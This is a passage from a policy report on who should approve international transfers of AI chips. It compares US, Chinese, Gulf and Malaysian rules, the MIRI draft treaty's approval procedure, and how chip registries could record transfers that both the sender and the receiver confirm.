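The US licences also seem to limit how many chips each buyer can receive. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the limit is "understood" to be 100,000 chips per company, but the published rule contains no such figure.

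### Beijing's separate decision

Chinese authorities approve purchases separately. By August 2026 the first H200s were entering the mainland under import licences that China issued case by case, and James reports that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. CNA also cites a July report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

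A Chinese company therefore needs the consent of both governments, although they never agreed on a common system. The January rule does not make a US licence depend on a Chinese one. Each government controls its own side of the border for its own reasons. Washington wants to keep the chips from military users and protect American supply, while Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, even though its companies are short of computing power. When two approvers act separately, a company can get only the smaller of the two amounts they allow. If the US allows it 100,000 chips and China permits 10,000, it gets 10,000.

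Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report that CNA carried, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington considers these chips to have already arrived, while Beijing considers them not yet to have entered the mainland. Together, 600,000 H200s have about 12 times the computing power that the 2025 framework would have allowed a country in its middle group. If all of them left the United States under the January rule, American customers must have bought at least 1.2 million.

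The anonymous estimate of 600,000 chips may be too high. At about $31,000 per chip, the price used for the Malaysian consignment, the stockpile would be worth nearly $19 billion. But *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The estimate could still be right if Nvidia sold most of the chips earlier or has not yet counted them as sales.

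On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The American rule is still in force but currently applies to little trade.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most complete attempt so far to give countries chip quotas. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but eased the requirement for destinations the United States trusted more. Companies in 18 close partner countries could buy freely under a licence exception. Licence applications for countries under an arms embargo faced denial. Every other country had a quota of about 49,900 H100s. BIS would have presumed approval for applications within the quota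 and normally refused those above it. A government could have roughly doubled its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls.

BIS would have counted chips bought under individual licences against this quota, by their TPP, but there were two large routes around it.

The country quotas had an exception for small buyers. If 100 companies in the same country had each used their full allowance, they could have brought in almost 170,000 H100s in one year, more than three times the country's quota. BIS would have had to make sure that these really were 100 separate companies.

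The other was Data Center Validated End User status, under which BIS would examine a data-centre operator once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. "Universal" status was for companies from the United States and the 18 partners, and came with the 25% and 7% limits on computing power abroad. "National" status was for companies from elsewhere. Such a company could hold about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025 and about 320,000 by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's ordinary quota. The quotas therefore mainly constrained larger buyers without validated status, and a country's total depended heavily on which of its companies BIS approved.

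BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it had been tested in practice, after objections from industry and some of the United States' partners. It promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster describe a period of uncertainty afterwards about which parts still applied. The worldwide licence requirement remained in the printed regulations for another 18 months. In July 2026 the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirmed that BIS was enforcing the requirement only for the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries outside the trusted groups, and for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries wherever they were. An exporter selling chips to India, for example, had to rely on the agency's guidance rather than the text of the regulation.

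The replacement that took effect in November 2026 has no country quotas. It also removed the exceptions for partner countries and small buyers, along with validated end user status, because the worldwide requirement they applied to no longer exists. A separate control on exporting model weights is gone too. In the five new licence countries, however, the change made the law stricter for small buyers. Under the 2025 rule, a Malaysian start-up buying 500 H100s would have qualified for the small-buyer exception, but now its supplier has to apply for a licence.

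### The draft of March 2026

Before BIS settled on this narrower approach, US officials considered another worldwide scheme. A draft from March 2026 would have matched scrutiny to the size of the purchase, with a light review for up to about 1,000 chips. At about 200,000 chips, the host country's government would have had to give assurances of its own. That is four times the AI Diffusion Rule's country quota, but the draft did not treat it as a ceiling.

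The draft did not become law. The rule BIS issued in November requires licences for particular countries and customers, but no advance assurances from host governments. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export law. Host governments therefore have a reason to police their data centres, although they sign nothing and have no say in which chips arrive.

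Under the March draft, the Malaysian consignment of 10,000 chips would have been too large for the light review and far too small to require assurances from Malaysia. Under the November rule, the number of chips matters less than the buyer's nationality and customers.

### Licences for the Gulf

The United States has approved chip exports to the Gulf through deals with specific companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

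In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences for part of the UAE's market with a list of approved recipients. The list includes UAE government agencies, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not automatically included. It also includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Listed recipients can receive advanced chips without a licence if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. The published rule sets no limit on quantity.

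Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that G42 and Core42 have this status for only 270 days. If they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. The condition is unusual because it concerns the companies' nationality rather than how they protect the chips, but it fits the rest of US policy, which also gives American-owned data centres in Malaysia easier access to chips.

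Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS weighs US security interests, the company's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role, and neither does the UAE's government. A company that isn't on the list needs a licence, with a presumption of approval.

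Approving a recipient only once saves work. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year under the July rule, which also covers some military and industrial goods. However, officials no longer examine each delivery before it leaves. Restrictions on military and other prohibited uses still apply, and BIS has an export control officer in the country, but it would probably learn of a problem only after the chips had arrived.

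### Malaysia's permit

Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through the country to another destination. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. If the Malaysian firm in the example wanted to resell 2,000 of its H100s to a Thai company, it would need both this permit and American permission for the re-export.

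Unlike in the case of the H200, the US and Malaysian governments want much the same thing here. Malaysia's permit gives its officials a chance to stop chips from being sent onward from Malaysia without American approval, which can also help protect the country's own access to them. But the permit does not cover the original delivery or a resale inside Malaysia, so neither appears in Malaysia's permit records. Both transfers need a US licence if the recipient is not American-owned.

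In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Importers would still not need Malaysia's permission.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Sender's duty | Receiver's duty | Approving state | Quota | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
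| US licence for Malaysia and four other countries | Apply to BIS and check the buyer's customers | Supply information; seek permission for resale | United States | None | In force since November 2026 |
| Exception for American-owned recipients in those five countries | Report monthly | Have US headquarters or a US ultimate parent | None for each shipment | None | In force since November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Apply for a licence or use an exception | Stay within the limits; data-centre operators could seek approved status | United States | 790,000,000 TPP per middle-group country, with separate limits for small buyers and approved operators | Never enforced; repealed November 2026 |
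| US rule on H200 sales to China | Apply, certify, and have each shipment tested | Screen customers, secure the site, disclose certain remote users | United States | 50% of US shipments of the same model, by TPP | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Chinese import approval for H200s | None known | Obtain permission to import | China | No published figure; reportedly under 200,000 chips in total | Operating case by case |
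| US draft of March 2026 | Undergo a review that depends on the size of the purchase | At about 200,000 chips, obtain the host government's assurances | United States, with host-government assurances for the largest purchases | None; the chip numbers set the level of review | Not adopted |
| US list of approved recipients in the UAE | Check that the final recipient and all end users are listed | Get on the list and stay on it | United States, once per recipient | None in the published rule | In force; G42 and Core42 approved until 6 April 2027 |
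| Malaysian permit for US AI chips | Give 30 days' notice and obtain a permit to ship onward | None under the permit | Malaysia, in addition to any US approval | None | In force since July 2025 |

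## Who should approve transfers under an international agreement?

Proposals for AI treaties focus more on tracking chips than on approving their transfer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the most explicit procedure for approving transfers.

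In this draft, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), a specialist staff under a Director-General, approves transfers. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, supervises the CTB. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, can recall them, and funds the whole organisation through its members' contributions.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Suppose that the United States and Malaysia have both joined, and the American cloud company wants to send its 10,000 H100s to the Malaysian firm. The transfer would go roughly like this:

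1. At least 14 days before the planned move, the CTB receives notice of it.
2. The two governments settle the route, the custody of the chips and the arrangements for receiving them with the CTB.
3. The CTB approves or refuses the transfer. Its approval must come before the chips leave.
4. Inspectors may watch the move.
5. The chips go into a data centre that Malaysia has declared, and appear in its next register.

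Governments update their registers only every 90 days, so the CTB would have to keep its own tally of the transfers it had approved since the last update.

The procedure also applies to moves inside a country. An American company moving 2,000 chips from Texas to Ohio would have to give two weeks' notice and get the CTB's approval. A company returning faulty chips to the manufacturer would seemingly have to do the same, because broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has certified their destruction.

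The draft allows an owner to move chips without prior approval for "safety or security reasons", for example if a flood threatened a data centre. The CTB and the Council would be told as soon as practicable, and the CTB would check that the move had happened as reported. The draft does not define these reasons further, and it has no rule for sending the chips back if there was no real emergency. A government could therefore use the exception to avoid asking for approval, though it would still have to disclose where the chips went.

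### Presumptions for members and outsiders

By default, the CTB would approve chip transfers within or between member states and deny transfers to anyone else. Scher and colleagues intend this difference to encourage countries to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in member states, where the CTB would monitor how the chips were used.

The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter. Even transfers between members are not presumed approved, and the whole Council has to agree after assessing the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce new ones for many. A country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. To discourage this, the draft also requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable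 its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

Other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones, could move freely between members but would need the CTB's authorisation to go to a non-member.

### The American and Chinese vetoes

Each Council member can veto any decision by the CTB. China could therefore block the shipment to Malaysia, over which it has no say today, and even the move from Texas to Ohio. The United States could likewise block a move between Beijing and Shanghai. The Council may delegate powers to the CTB, but its members can still veto how the CTB uses those powers.

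The draft requires written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector for training runs large enough to need approval. A chip transfer can go ahead without that consent if the CTB approves it and neither government objects. This process is much easier to run when most transfers are routine.

The draft sets no deadline for a veto. If the United States could object a month after the CTB had approved a shipment, the chips might already be running in Malaysia. The effect of vetoing a refusal is also unclear. If the CTB refused a sale and China vetoed that refusal, the sale would presumably still lack approval, so a veto could block a transfer but not force one through.

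### Other possible approvers

| Approver | Information | Conflicts of interest | Speed | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting state alone | Knows its exporters; sees less of what happens abroad | Gains from sales and from holding back rivals | Weeks to months | High |
| Both states | Know both ends of the transfer | May both want a sale that harms a third country | That of the slower state | High, in two capitals |
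| International agency | Has registers and factory records from all members | Few commercial ones, but depends on its funders | Untested | Depends on vetoes and budget |
| Accredited private auditor | Knows what it has inspected | Its client usually pays it | Fast | Mostly through its accreditation |
| Manufacturer | Knows each chip and its first buyer | Profits from new sales and may lose from resales | Fast | From its home government |
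| Automatic approval | Has only what is in the registry | Those of whoever writes the conditions | Almost immediate | High when the conditions are set, low in single cases |

One advantage of leaving approval to exporting states is that there are few of them. Belfield thinks an agreement would need the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly note that when export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, fewer governments have to cooperate in verification.

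An exporting state that approves transfers has interests of its own. The US government, for instance, collects 25% on the H200 sales to China that it approves. China would have little reason to accept American approvals as proof that America's allies were within a quota.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would limit exporters' discretion by having an international AI agency judge which importing countries met its safeguards and could therefore receive advanced chips in large quantities. The agency would make one decision per country instead of thousands about individual shipments, but nobody outside the exporting state would examine a shipment such as the 10,000 chips going to Malaysia.

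Requiring both states to approve brings in the receiving government, which knows its own data centres better than the exporting government does. Joint approval can be slow, as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong show. It also does little to enforce a treaty limit when the two governments are allies, so someone outside the deal has to check the transfer. If the United States and an ally both approved a shipment that put the ally over its quota, for example, China would otherwise have no way to object.

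Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that national agencies issue licences under rules set by an international council. The council, under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, would decide which chips to control, classify buyers and set how many chips they may receive. Their model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries agree on lists of sensitive goods and each licenses its own exports. The national agencies already exist, so the scheme could start sooner than the CTB. However, each agency would judge applications from its own country's companies, and a lenient one could approve too many transfers.

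Private auditors are better suited to checking facts than to approving transfers. They can confirm that a shipment contains 10,000 H100s with the right serial numbers, much as American laboratories now test shipments to China. Whether the buyer should have the chips is a political judgement, and a firm that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Al Ramiah and colleagues assign data-centre audits to certified third parties and leave approval to governments.

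Nvidia knows more than any auditor about its chips and their first buyers, but as an approver it would be ruling on its own sales and on resales of used chips that compete with its new ones. Banks also have to vet their own customers, and they can fail to do it properly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks.

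With automatic approval, software would clear a transfer if it met set conditions, such as that the chips are on the register, the buyer has enough headroom, the destination is a declared data centre, and neither party is under investigation. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something similar for licences that chips would need in order to keep running. Renewal could be automatic in normal circumstances, but the authority could refuse it if, say, the chip had moved to a prohibited country. The weakness of automatic approval is that it relies on the registry being accurate. A company that had successfully lied about its beneficial owner would pass every time, so officials would still have to investigate a random sample of approved transfers.

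Splitting approvals between software and an international agency looks more workable than relying on either alone. The MIRI draft already presumes approval for transfers among members, so software could issue most of those approvals while the CTB's staff studied the unusual cases. How much this would help depends on the number of applications.

### How many applications would there be?

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. No one has published a figure for how many would need approval to move each year, so the following calculation rests on three assumptions:

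- A fifth of the chips move each year.
- Each application covers 1,000 chips.
- Applications arrive evenly through the year, and each stays open for 14 days.

applications per year = 20,200,000 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 4,040

applications pending = 4,040 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 155

The size of the lots and the time each decision takes make a great difference. The last column uses 90 days, the time the US executive order on export licensing allows for the whole process.

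| Chips per application | Applications per year | Pending if each takes 14 days | Pending if each takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,040 | 155 | 996 |
| 100 | 40,400 | 1,550 | 9,962 |
| 16 | 252,500 | 9,685 | 62,260 |

If each application took an official two working days, and officials worked 220 days a year, the CTB would need about 37 officials for lots of 1,000 and 367 for lots of 100. These figures exclude any inspectors who travelled to watch the moves. An international agency could easily manage 37 officials and probably 367, but lots of 16 would require about 2,300.

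If software instead cleared 90% of the applications, officials would review 4,040 cases a year with lots of 100, the same number as if they reviewed every application with lots of 1,000.

A fifth may well be too low. Every new chip must travel from the factory to a data centre, so if the world's stock doubled in a year, new chips alone would require 20,200 applications, each covering 1,000 chips. A chip might also need several approvals on its way from the factory to a server assembler and then to its owner.

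Some chips would never appear in an application, so states would have to find them before an approver could decide on their transfer. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

### Thresholds, deadlines and silence

The 14-day notice in the MIRI draft applies to any transfer of AI chips, however small. Read literally, the rule would require a university to get approval from an international body to buy a single H100. This is probably not the intention, because Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that they chose not to require formal registration of every sale of loose chips.

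A minimum of 16 H100-equivalents would match the draft's definition of a cluster that needs monitoring. But a buyer who wanted 1,000 chips could order them in 63 lots, so the minimum would have to apply to a beneficial owner's total purchases over a longer period, such as a year. The minimum might also have to change quickly. The draft lets the Director-General change the size at which clusters must be monitored immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

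The draft sets no deadline for the CTB's decision, since the 14 days are only the minimum notice. The presumption of approval affects what the CTB should decide but not when. Because a transfer cannot proceed without the CTB's approval, an official under pressure from a powerful government could block it by leaving the application unanswered, and no one would have to defend a refusal.

Under the opposite rule, a transfer would count as approved if the CTB had not replied within 14 days. Companies could plan their deliveries, and stalling would no longer block a transfer. However, a state that wanted to get one bad transfer through could submit it along with 5,000 harmless ones and hope that the staff would not reach it in time. Any application they failed to read would be approved without review, so the state would only have notified the CTB of the transfer.

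The effect of silence could instead depend on the risk. Silence could mean approval for small transfers between declared data centres in member states, and refusal for transfers involving non-members or chip-making equipment, where mistakes are harder to undo. For large transfers between members, the CTB could extend its deadline once if it gave a reason, but would then have to decide.

### Refusals and appeals

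The draft names the risks that the Council must assess for chip-making equipment, but it has no such list for chips. The obvious grounds for refusing a transfer between members are that the buyer lacks headroom, the destination is undeclared, the chips are missing from the register or the application contains false information. A published list of grounds would make it harder to refuse for unrelated reasons. Written reasons for a refusal would also let an honest applicant correct a mistake and apply again, although the CTB might have to withhold details that came from a government's intelligence service.

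The draft also has no special appeal process for transfers, only a general procedure for disputes between member states. When one state raises a concern about another, the second must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the first state can ask the Executive Council for help. This is fast for arms control (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a reply), but the procedure is poorly suited to refused transfers. A company cannot start it, and if the United States had vetoed the transfer, it could also block the appeal, because the Council acts only by consensus.

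An independent panel could hear appeals about facts, such as whether the buyer had too little headroom. The American and Chinese governments would be less likely to let a panel overrule them on questions of security.

### Objections and replies

In a trade dispute, Washington or Beijing could use its veto to hold up shipments that posed no danger until it got a concession on something else. Scher and colleagues defend the Council's structure by arguing that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer parties have to consent. That is a good argument for giving both countries a veto over the rules, but a weaker one for a veto over each shipment. The threat of retaliation might stop the two governments from blocking each other's transfers, but Malaysia has no veto to retaliate with. Limiting vetoes to large transfers, stated security grounds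 and a fixed number of days would reduce the problem.

Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. The CTB must guard confidential information, and Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But their draft also requires the CTB to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each can do its own verification. Both governments would learn two weeks in advance how many chips the Malaysian firm was buying and from whom. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan.

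Companies may oppose such disclosure. Belfield writes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect secrets. An approver could protect secrets too, since it needs to know the number of chips, the owner and the destination, but not what models the buyer plans to train.

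Some governments will see the arrangement as a loss of sovereignty. Scher and colleagues reply that chips could stay in private ownership, that members would keep access to them, and that any state could withdraw, though it would have to give up its large clusters. They would also allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive sites such as military data centres, but they make no similar exception to the duty to notify transfers. An intelligence agency that wanted to move its own AI chips would have to tell the CTB, and through it the US and Chinese governments.

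A related complaint about Belfield's plan is that it would divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. He expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this. He replies that US export controls already restrict access worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to qualify.

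Taiwan is the most awkward case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. This could bring inspectors into TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status, but it would not resolve how TSMC's equipment purchases are approved. If Taiwan counted as a non-member, the CTB would presume denial whenever TSMC wanted to buy a lithography machine from the Netherlands. If Taiwan were treated as a member, the purchase would need the Council's unanimous consent, so China could veto equipment for Taiwan's most important company.

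## Must both the sender and the receiver authorise a transfer?

Every approver, whether BIS or a treaty body, relies on somebody to tell it which chips are moving and who will have them afterwards. A registry could accept the sender's report alone, or the receiver's alone. It could also require two-sided authorisation, where a transfer takes effect only after both have confirmed it, either with or without an approver's consent as well. Existing rules and proposals include versions of all four options, but few explain their choice.

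### The four rules in practice and on paper

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) contains the most detailed sender-only rule, drafted as text for the US export regulations. It makes "the owner prior to the transfer" responsible for reporting changes of ownership or location that involve a foreign company or site. The report would list every serial number, the new owner and the new address. It would be due by the end of the following month, so BIS might not hear of a sale on 1 March until 30 April. Sastry and colleagues also put the duty on the supply side, with chip producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers. Both proposals require the sender to report a transfer, whereas a sender-only authorisation rule would go further and have the registry move the chips to another account whenever the sender told it to.

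In Scher and Thiergart's registry, owners and data-centre operators register the chips they have, and a sale requires an update giving the new owner and location. Since each owner has to register its own chips, the duty to record a sale falls most naturally on the buyer.

OHGOOD would ask both parties to authorise a transfer. The US rule on H200 sales to China comes close to making the recipient an approver, since IAPS notes that BIS bases its decision on plans from both the exporter and the final recipient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that policy as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. Managed access depends on the receiver's promises, which hardly matter under a ban.

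### Five ways for the record to go wrong

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the four rules, so the entries below are original analysis. They assume that the registry has checked each account holder's identity but cannot yet query the chips.

| Failure | Sender only | Receiver only | Both | Both plus approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sale that never happened | Gets through | Fails if the named buyer is honest | Fails if the named buyer is honest | Fails if the named buyer is honest |
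| Chips or liabilities assigned to an unwilling receiver | Gets through | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stolen account | Thief needs the sender's account | Thief needs any receiver's account | Thief needs the sender's account and a cooperative receiver | The same, but the approver may notice |
| Honest error in quantity | Stays until an audit | Stays until an audit | Comes to light if each side counts separately | The same, and the approver may also count |
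| Collusion | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through | Fails only if the approver has evidence of its own |

OHGOOD's main argument, which concerns the first failure, is that the buyer must at least confirm the transfer, because otherwise a seller could claim to have passed on chips that it had kept. For example, the American cloud company could report sending its 10,000 H100s to Malaysia but leave them running in Texas. Its registered total would fall by 10,000, so it could buy 10,000 more, and inspectors would look for the old ones in Malaysia. The Malaysian firm would have good reason not to confirm the transfer, since chips it never received would use up its quota.

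The buyer can also prove its claim more easily. If each chip contained a secret key, the buyer could have all 10,000 sign a message from the registry. The seller has no equivalent test, because failing to produce a signature does not prove that a company no longer has the chip.

OHGOOD would still ask the seller to confirm the transfer. Two parties checking the same details should make fewer mistakes, and the registry could hold a seller liable for confirming a false entry. A reseller with 10,000 chips in boxes is also unlikely to unpack, install and switch on each one to get its signature before selling it again, so the seller's confirmation has to serve as evidence instead. Under a receiver-only rule, a company could also register chips that belong to somebody else, a weakness OHGOOD does not discuss.

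If only the sender has to authorise a transfer, a company can also get rid of chips it no longer wants to be accountable for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working, so a company with 3,000 broken chips could assign them to a rival. The rival would lose that much of its unused quota and have to explain to inspectors why it could not show them the chips.

Two-sided authorisation offers limited protection against stolen accounts, because a thief who controls the sender's account can set up a company and confirm as the receiver. This matters most for quota, since a thief could resell it within minutes and no hardware would be missing. A waiting period and a phone call to a named officer at the sender would probably help more than a second confirmation.

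Account recovery can also defeat the rule. If one help desk can reset the passwords of both the sender and the receiver, whoever controls the help desk can confirm for both. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a Chinese security company, describes a similar weakness in a model of the company's own protocol. Triggering a protected action by the ordinary route takes five independently controlled parties, but a route through certificate replacement takes only three.

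Requiring both parties to authorise a transfer makes honest errors easier to catch, provided that the receiver does its own count. If the sender types 1,000 instead of 10,000 and the receiver only has to click "accept", both will confirm the wrong number. For US exports, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that an auditor, the exporter or BIS check the receiving warehouse's reports and inventory logs against the quantities on the shipper's manifest.

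Confirmations from the sender and the receiver don't help if both want the same false record. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged use of non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors after the real machines had left. People willing to do that could easily file two matching forms. An approver can stop them only with information from outside the deal, such as factory records or a proper inspection.

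A second confirmation is more useful when the two parties want different things. Under a quota, the seller wants the chips off its account, while the buyer wants them added to its own as late as possible, so each has a reason to catch the other's false entries. Under an export control without quotas, both may want the sale to go through, in which case the approver learns little from the second confirmation.

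Because of the same conflict of interest, a buyer might take delivery and never confirm it. The chips would then run in the buyer's data centre but count against the seller. OHGOOD's refundable deposit would give the buyer some reason to register them, but this incentive is worth only about 1% of the price each year. A deadline would work better. Once a carrier has documented the delivery, the buyer could have seven days to count the chips, after which the registry would add the full quantity to the buyer's account. Before shipment, however, silence should count as a refusal. Otherwise, senders could again assign chips to companies that had never agreed to take them.

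### Consent by companies and consent by states

A shipment from the United States to Malaysia could need four consents, from two companies and two governments. The companies know facts such as how many chips are in the crates and which building they are going to, while the governments decide whether to allow the sale.

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the two governments and the treaty's technical body to arrange how receipt is handled, and neither company confirms the transfer separately. If Malaysia's government reported that all 10,000 chips had arrived, it would usually be passing on the receiving company's count. A better record would contain that count under the company's name and a statement from the government that it accepts responsibility for having the chips on its territory.

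The receiving government also matters because it can punish a false confirmation. Foreign resellers are already liable under US export law, and Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine them without another government's help. But criminal cases require extradition, and tracing chips through a foreign company's records may be impractical without its government's formal cooperation. IAPS thinks BIS has almost no leverage over H200s once they are in China.

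Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* suggests that the United States could threaten to cut foreign organisations off from American supply chains if they fail to report transfers between themselves. This could work on a Malaysian data-centre firm that wants the next generation of chips, but it would not deter a shell company set up for a single purchase. Malaysian police, however, could search the shell company's premises.

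A government's consent cannot replace its company's, or vice versa. The government might welcome 10,000 chips that the company never ordered, or want to keep out chips that the company did order, as with the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If the two governments have no agreement, the registry could only record that each had consented under its own law.

### From offer to final entry

No published proposal sets out a complete procedure for both the sender and the receiver to authorise transfers of chips and quotas. The sequence below combines parts of several proposals with steps original to this report.

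| Step | Who acts | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offer | Sender | Lists the serial numbers, receiver, route and dates | Own analysis |
| 2. Acceptance | Receiver | Agrees to take the chips and any conditions | OHGOOD for asking both sides; the timing is own analysis |
| 3. Headroom check | Registry | Compares the consignment with the receiver's unused quota | Own analysis |
| 4. Reservation | Registry | Sets aside quota for the consignment | Own analysis |
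| 5. Approval | Approver | Approves or refuses, after at least 14 days' notice | Scher and colleagues |
| 6. Shipment | Sender and carriers | Move the chips and record each change of custody | Scher and colleagues |
| 7. Confirmed receipt | Receiver | Scans what has arrived; the registry compares it with the offer | Avellar and Grunewald for the comparison; its use here is own analysis |
| 8. Final entry | Registry | Moves the chips that arrived from one account to the other | Own analysis |

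The receiver has to accept before any quota is reserved, or a rival could fill a company's quota with sham offers. The quota is reserved before approval because a decision can take weeks. The reservation should lapse if the approver refuses or the chips do not leave by an agreed date. If the authorities have set conditions, such as a ban on certain remote customers, the receiver sees them at step 2. If the approver adds a condition at step 5, the receiver would have to accept again.

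Now suppose the American company has a quota of 60,000 H100-equivalents and holds 50,000. The Malaysian firm has a quota of 20,000 and holds 8,000. The American company sends 10,000 H100s, but only 9,940 arrive.

| Stage | Seller: held | Seller: headroom | Buyer: held | Buyer: reserved | Buyer: headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Reservation | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
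| Approval and shipment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Final entry for 9,940 chips | 40,060 | 19,940 | 17,940 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Search ends, 60 still missing | 40,060 | 19,940 | 17,940 | 0 | 2,060 |

The buyer's headroom falls when it reserves quota, weeks before it has the chips, while the seller's rises only at the final entry, and only for the 9,940 chips that arrived. The buyer can use those chips immediately, because one missing crate doesn't justify delaying the rest.

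The seller answers to the registry for the missing 60 chips, which stay on its account, as stolen chips would. The buyer keeps 60 units of quota reserved during a search of, say, 30 days, in case a crate went to the wrong warehouse. If the chips turn up and reach the buyer, the final totals are 40,000 and 18,000. If they don't, the buyer gets its reserved quota back, and the investigation continues at the seller's end.

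Sixty chips are only 0.6% of the consignment, but they are worth about $1.9 million and have almost four times the computing power that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. The sale contract may make the carrier, an insurer or the buyer bear the financial loss. This should not affect the registry, because otherwise a seller could use the contract to escape responsibility for missing chips.

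A dishonest buyer could exploit this rule by hiding 60 chips and reporting a shortage. The registry would then hold the seller responsible for chips the buyer secretly had. For large consignments, someone from each side should therefore watch the crates being opened, or an inspector should count the chips at the handover. Serial numbers also help, because the buyer's scan shows which 60 chips are missing. If one later appears in the buyer's building, the buyer has to explain it.

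Keeping the sender responsible until receipt would change current US practice. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. Companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid information. Even so, CNAS argues that the rules reward companies for knowing as little as possible about the final owner. A seller with 10,000 chips still on its account would want to know where they were, at least until the buyer confirmed receipt.

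After that, the buyer should be responsible for the chips, although the seller may keep some duties, such as reporting diversion and tampering, which the pending Chip Security Act would require.

### Fewer false records, more stalled transfers

Some illustrative numbers show what the second confirmation gains and costs. None of them are measurements. Suppose that each side independently enters a false confirmation 1% of the time, and that a false record needs both:

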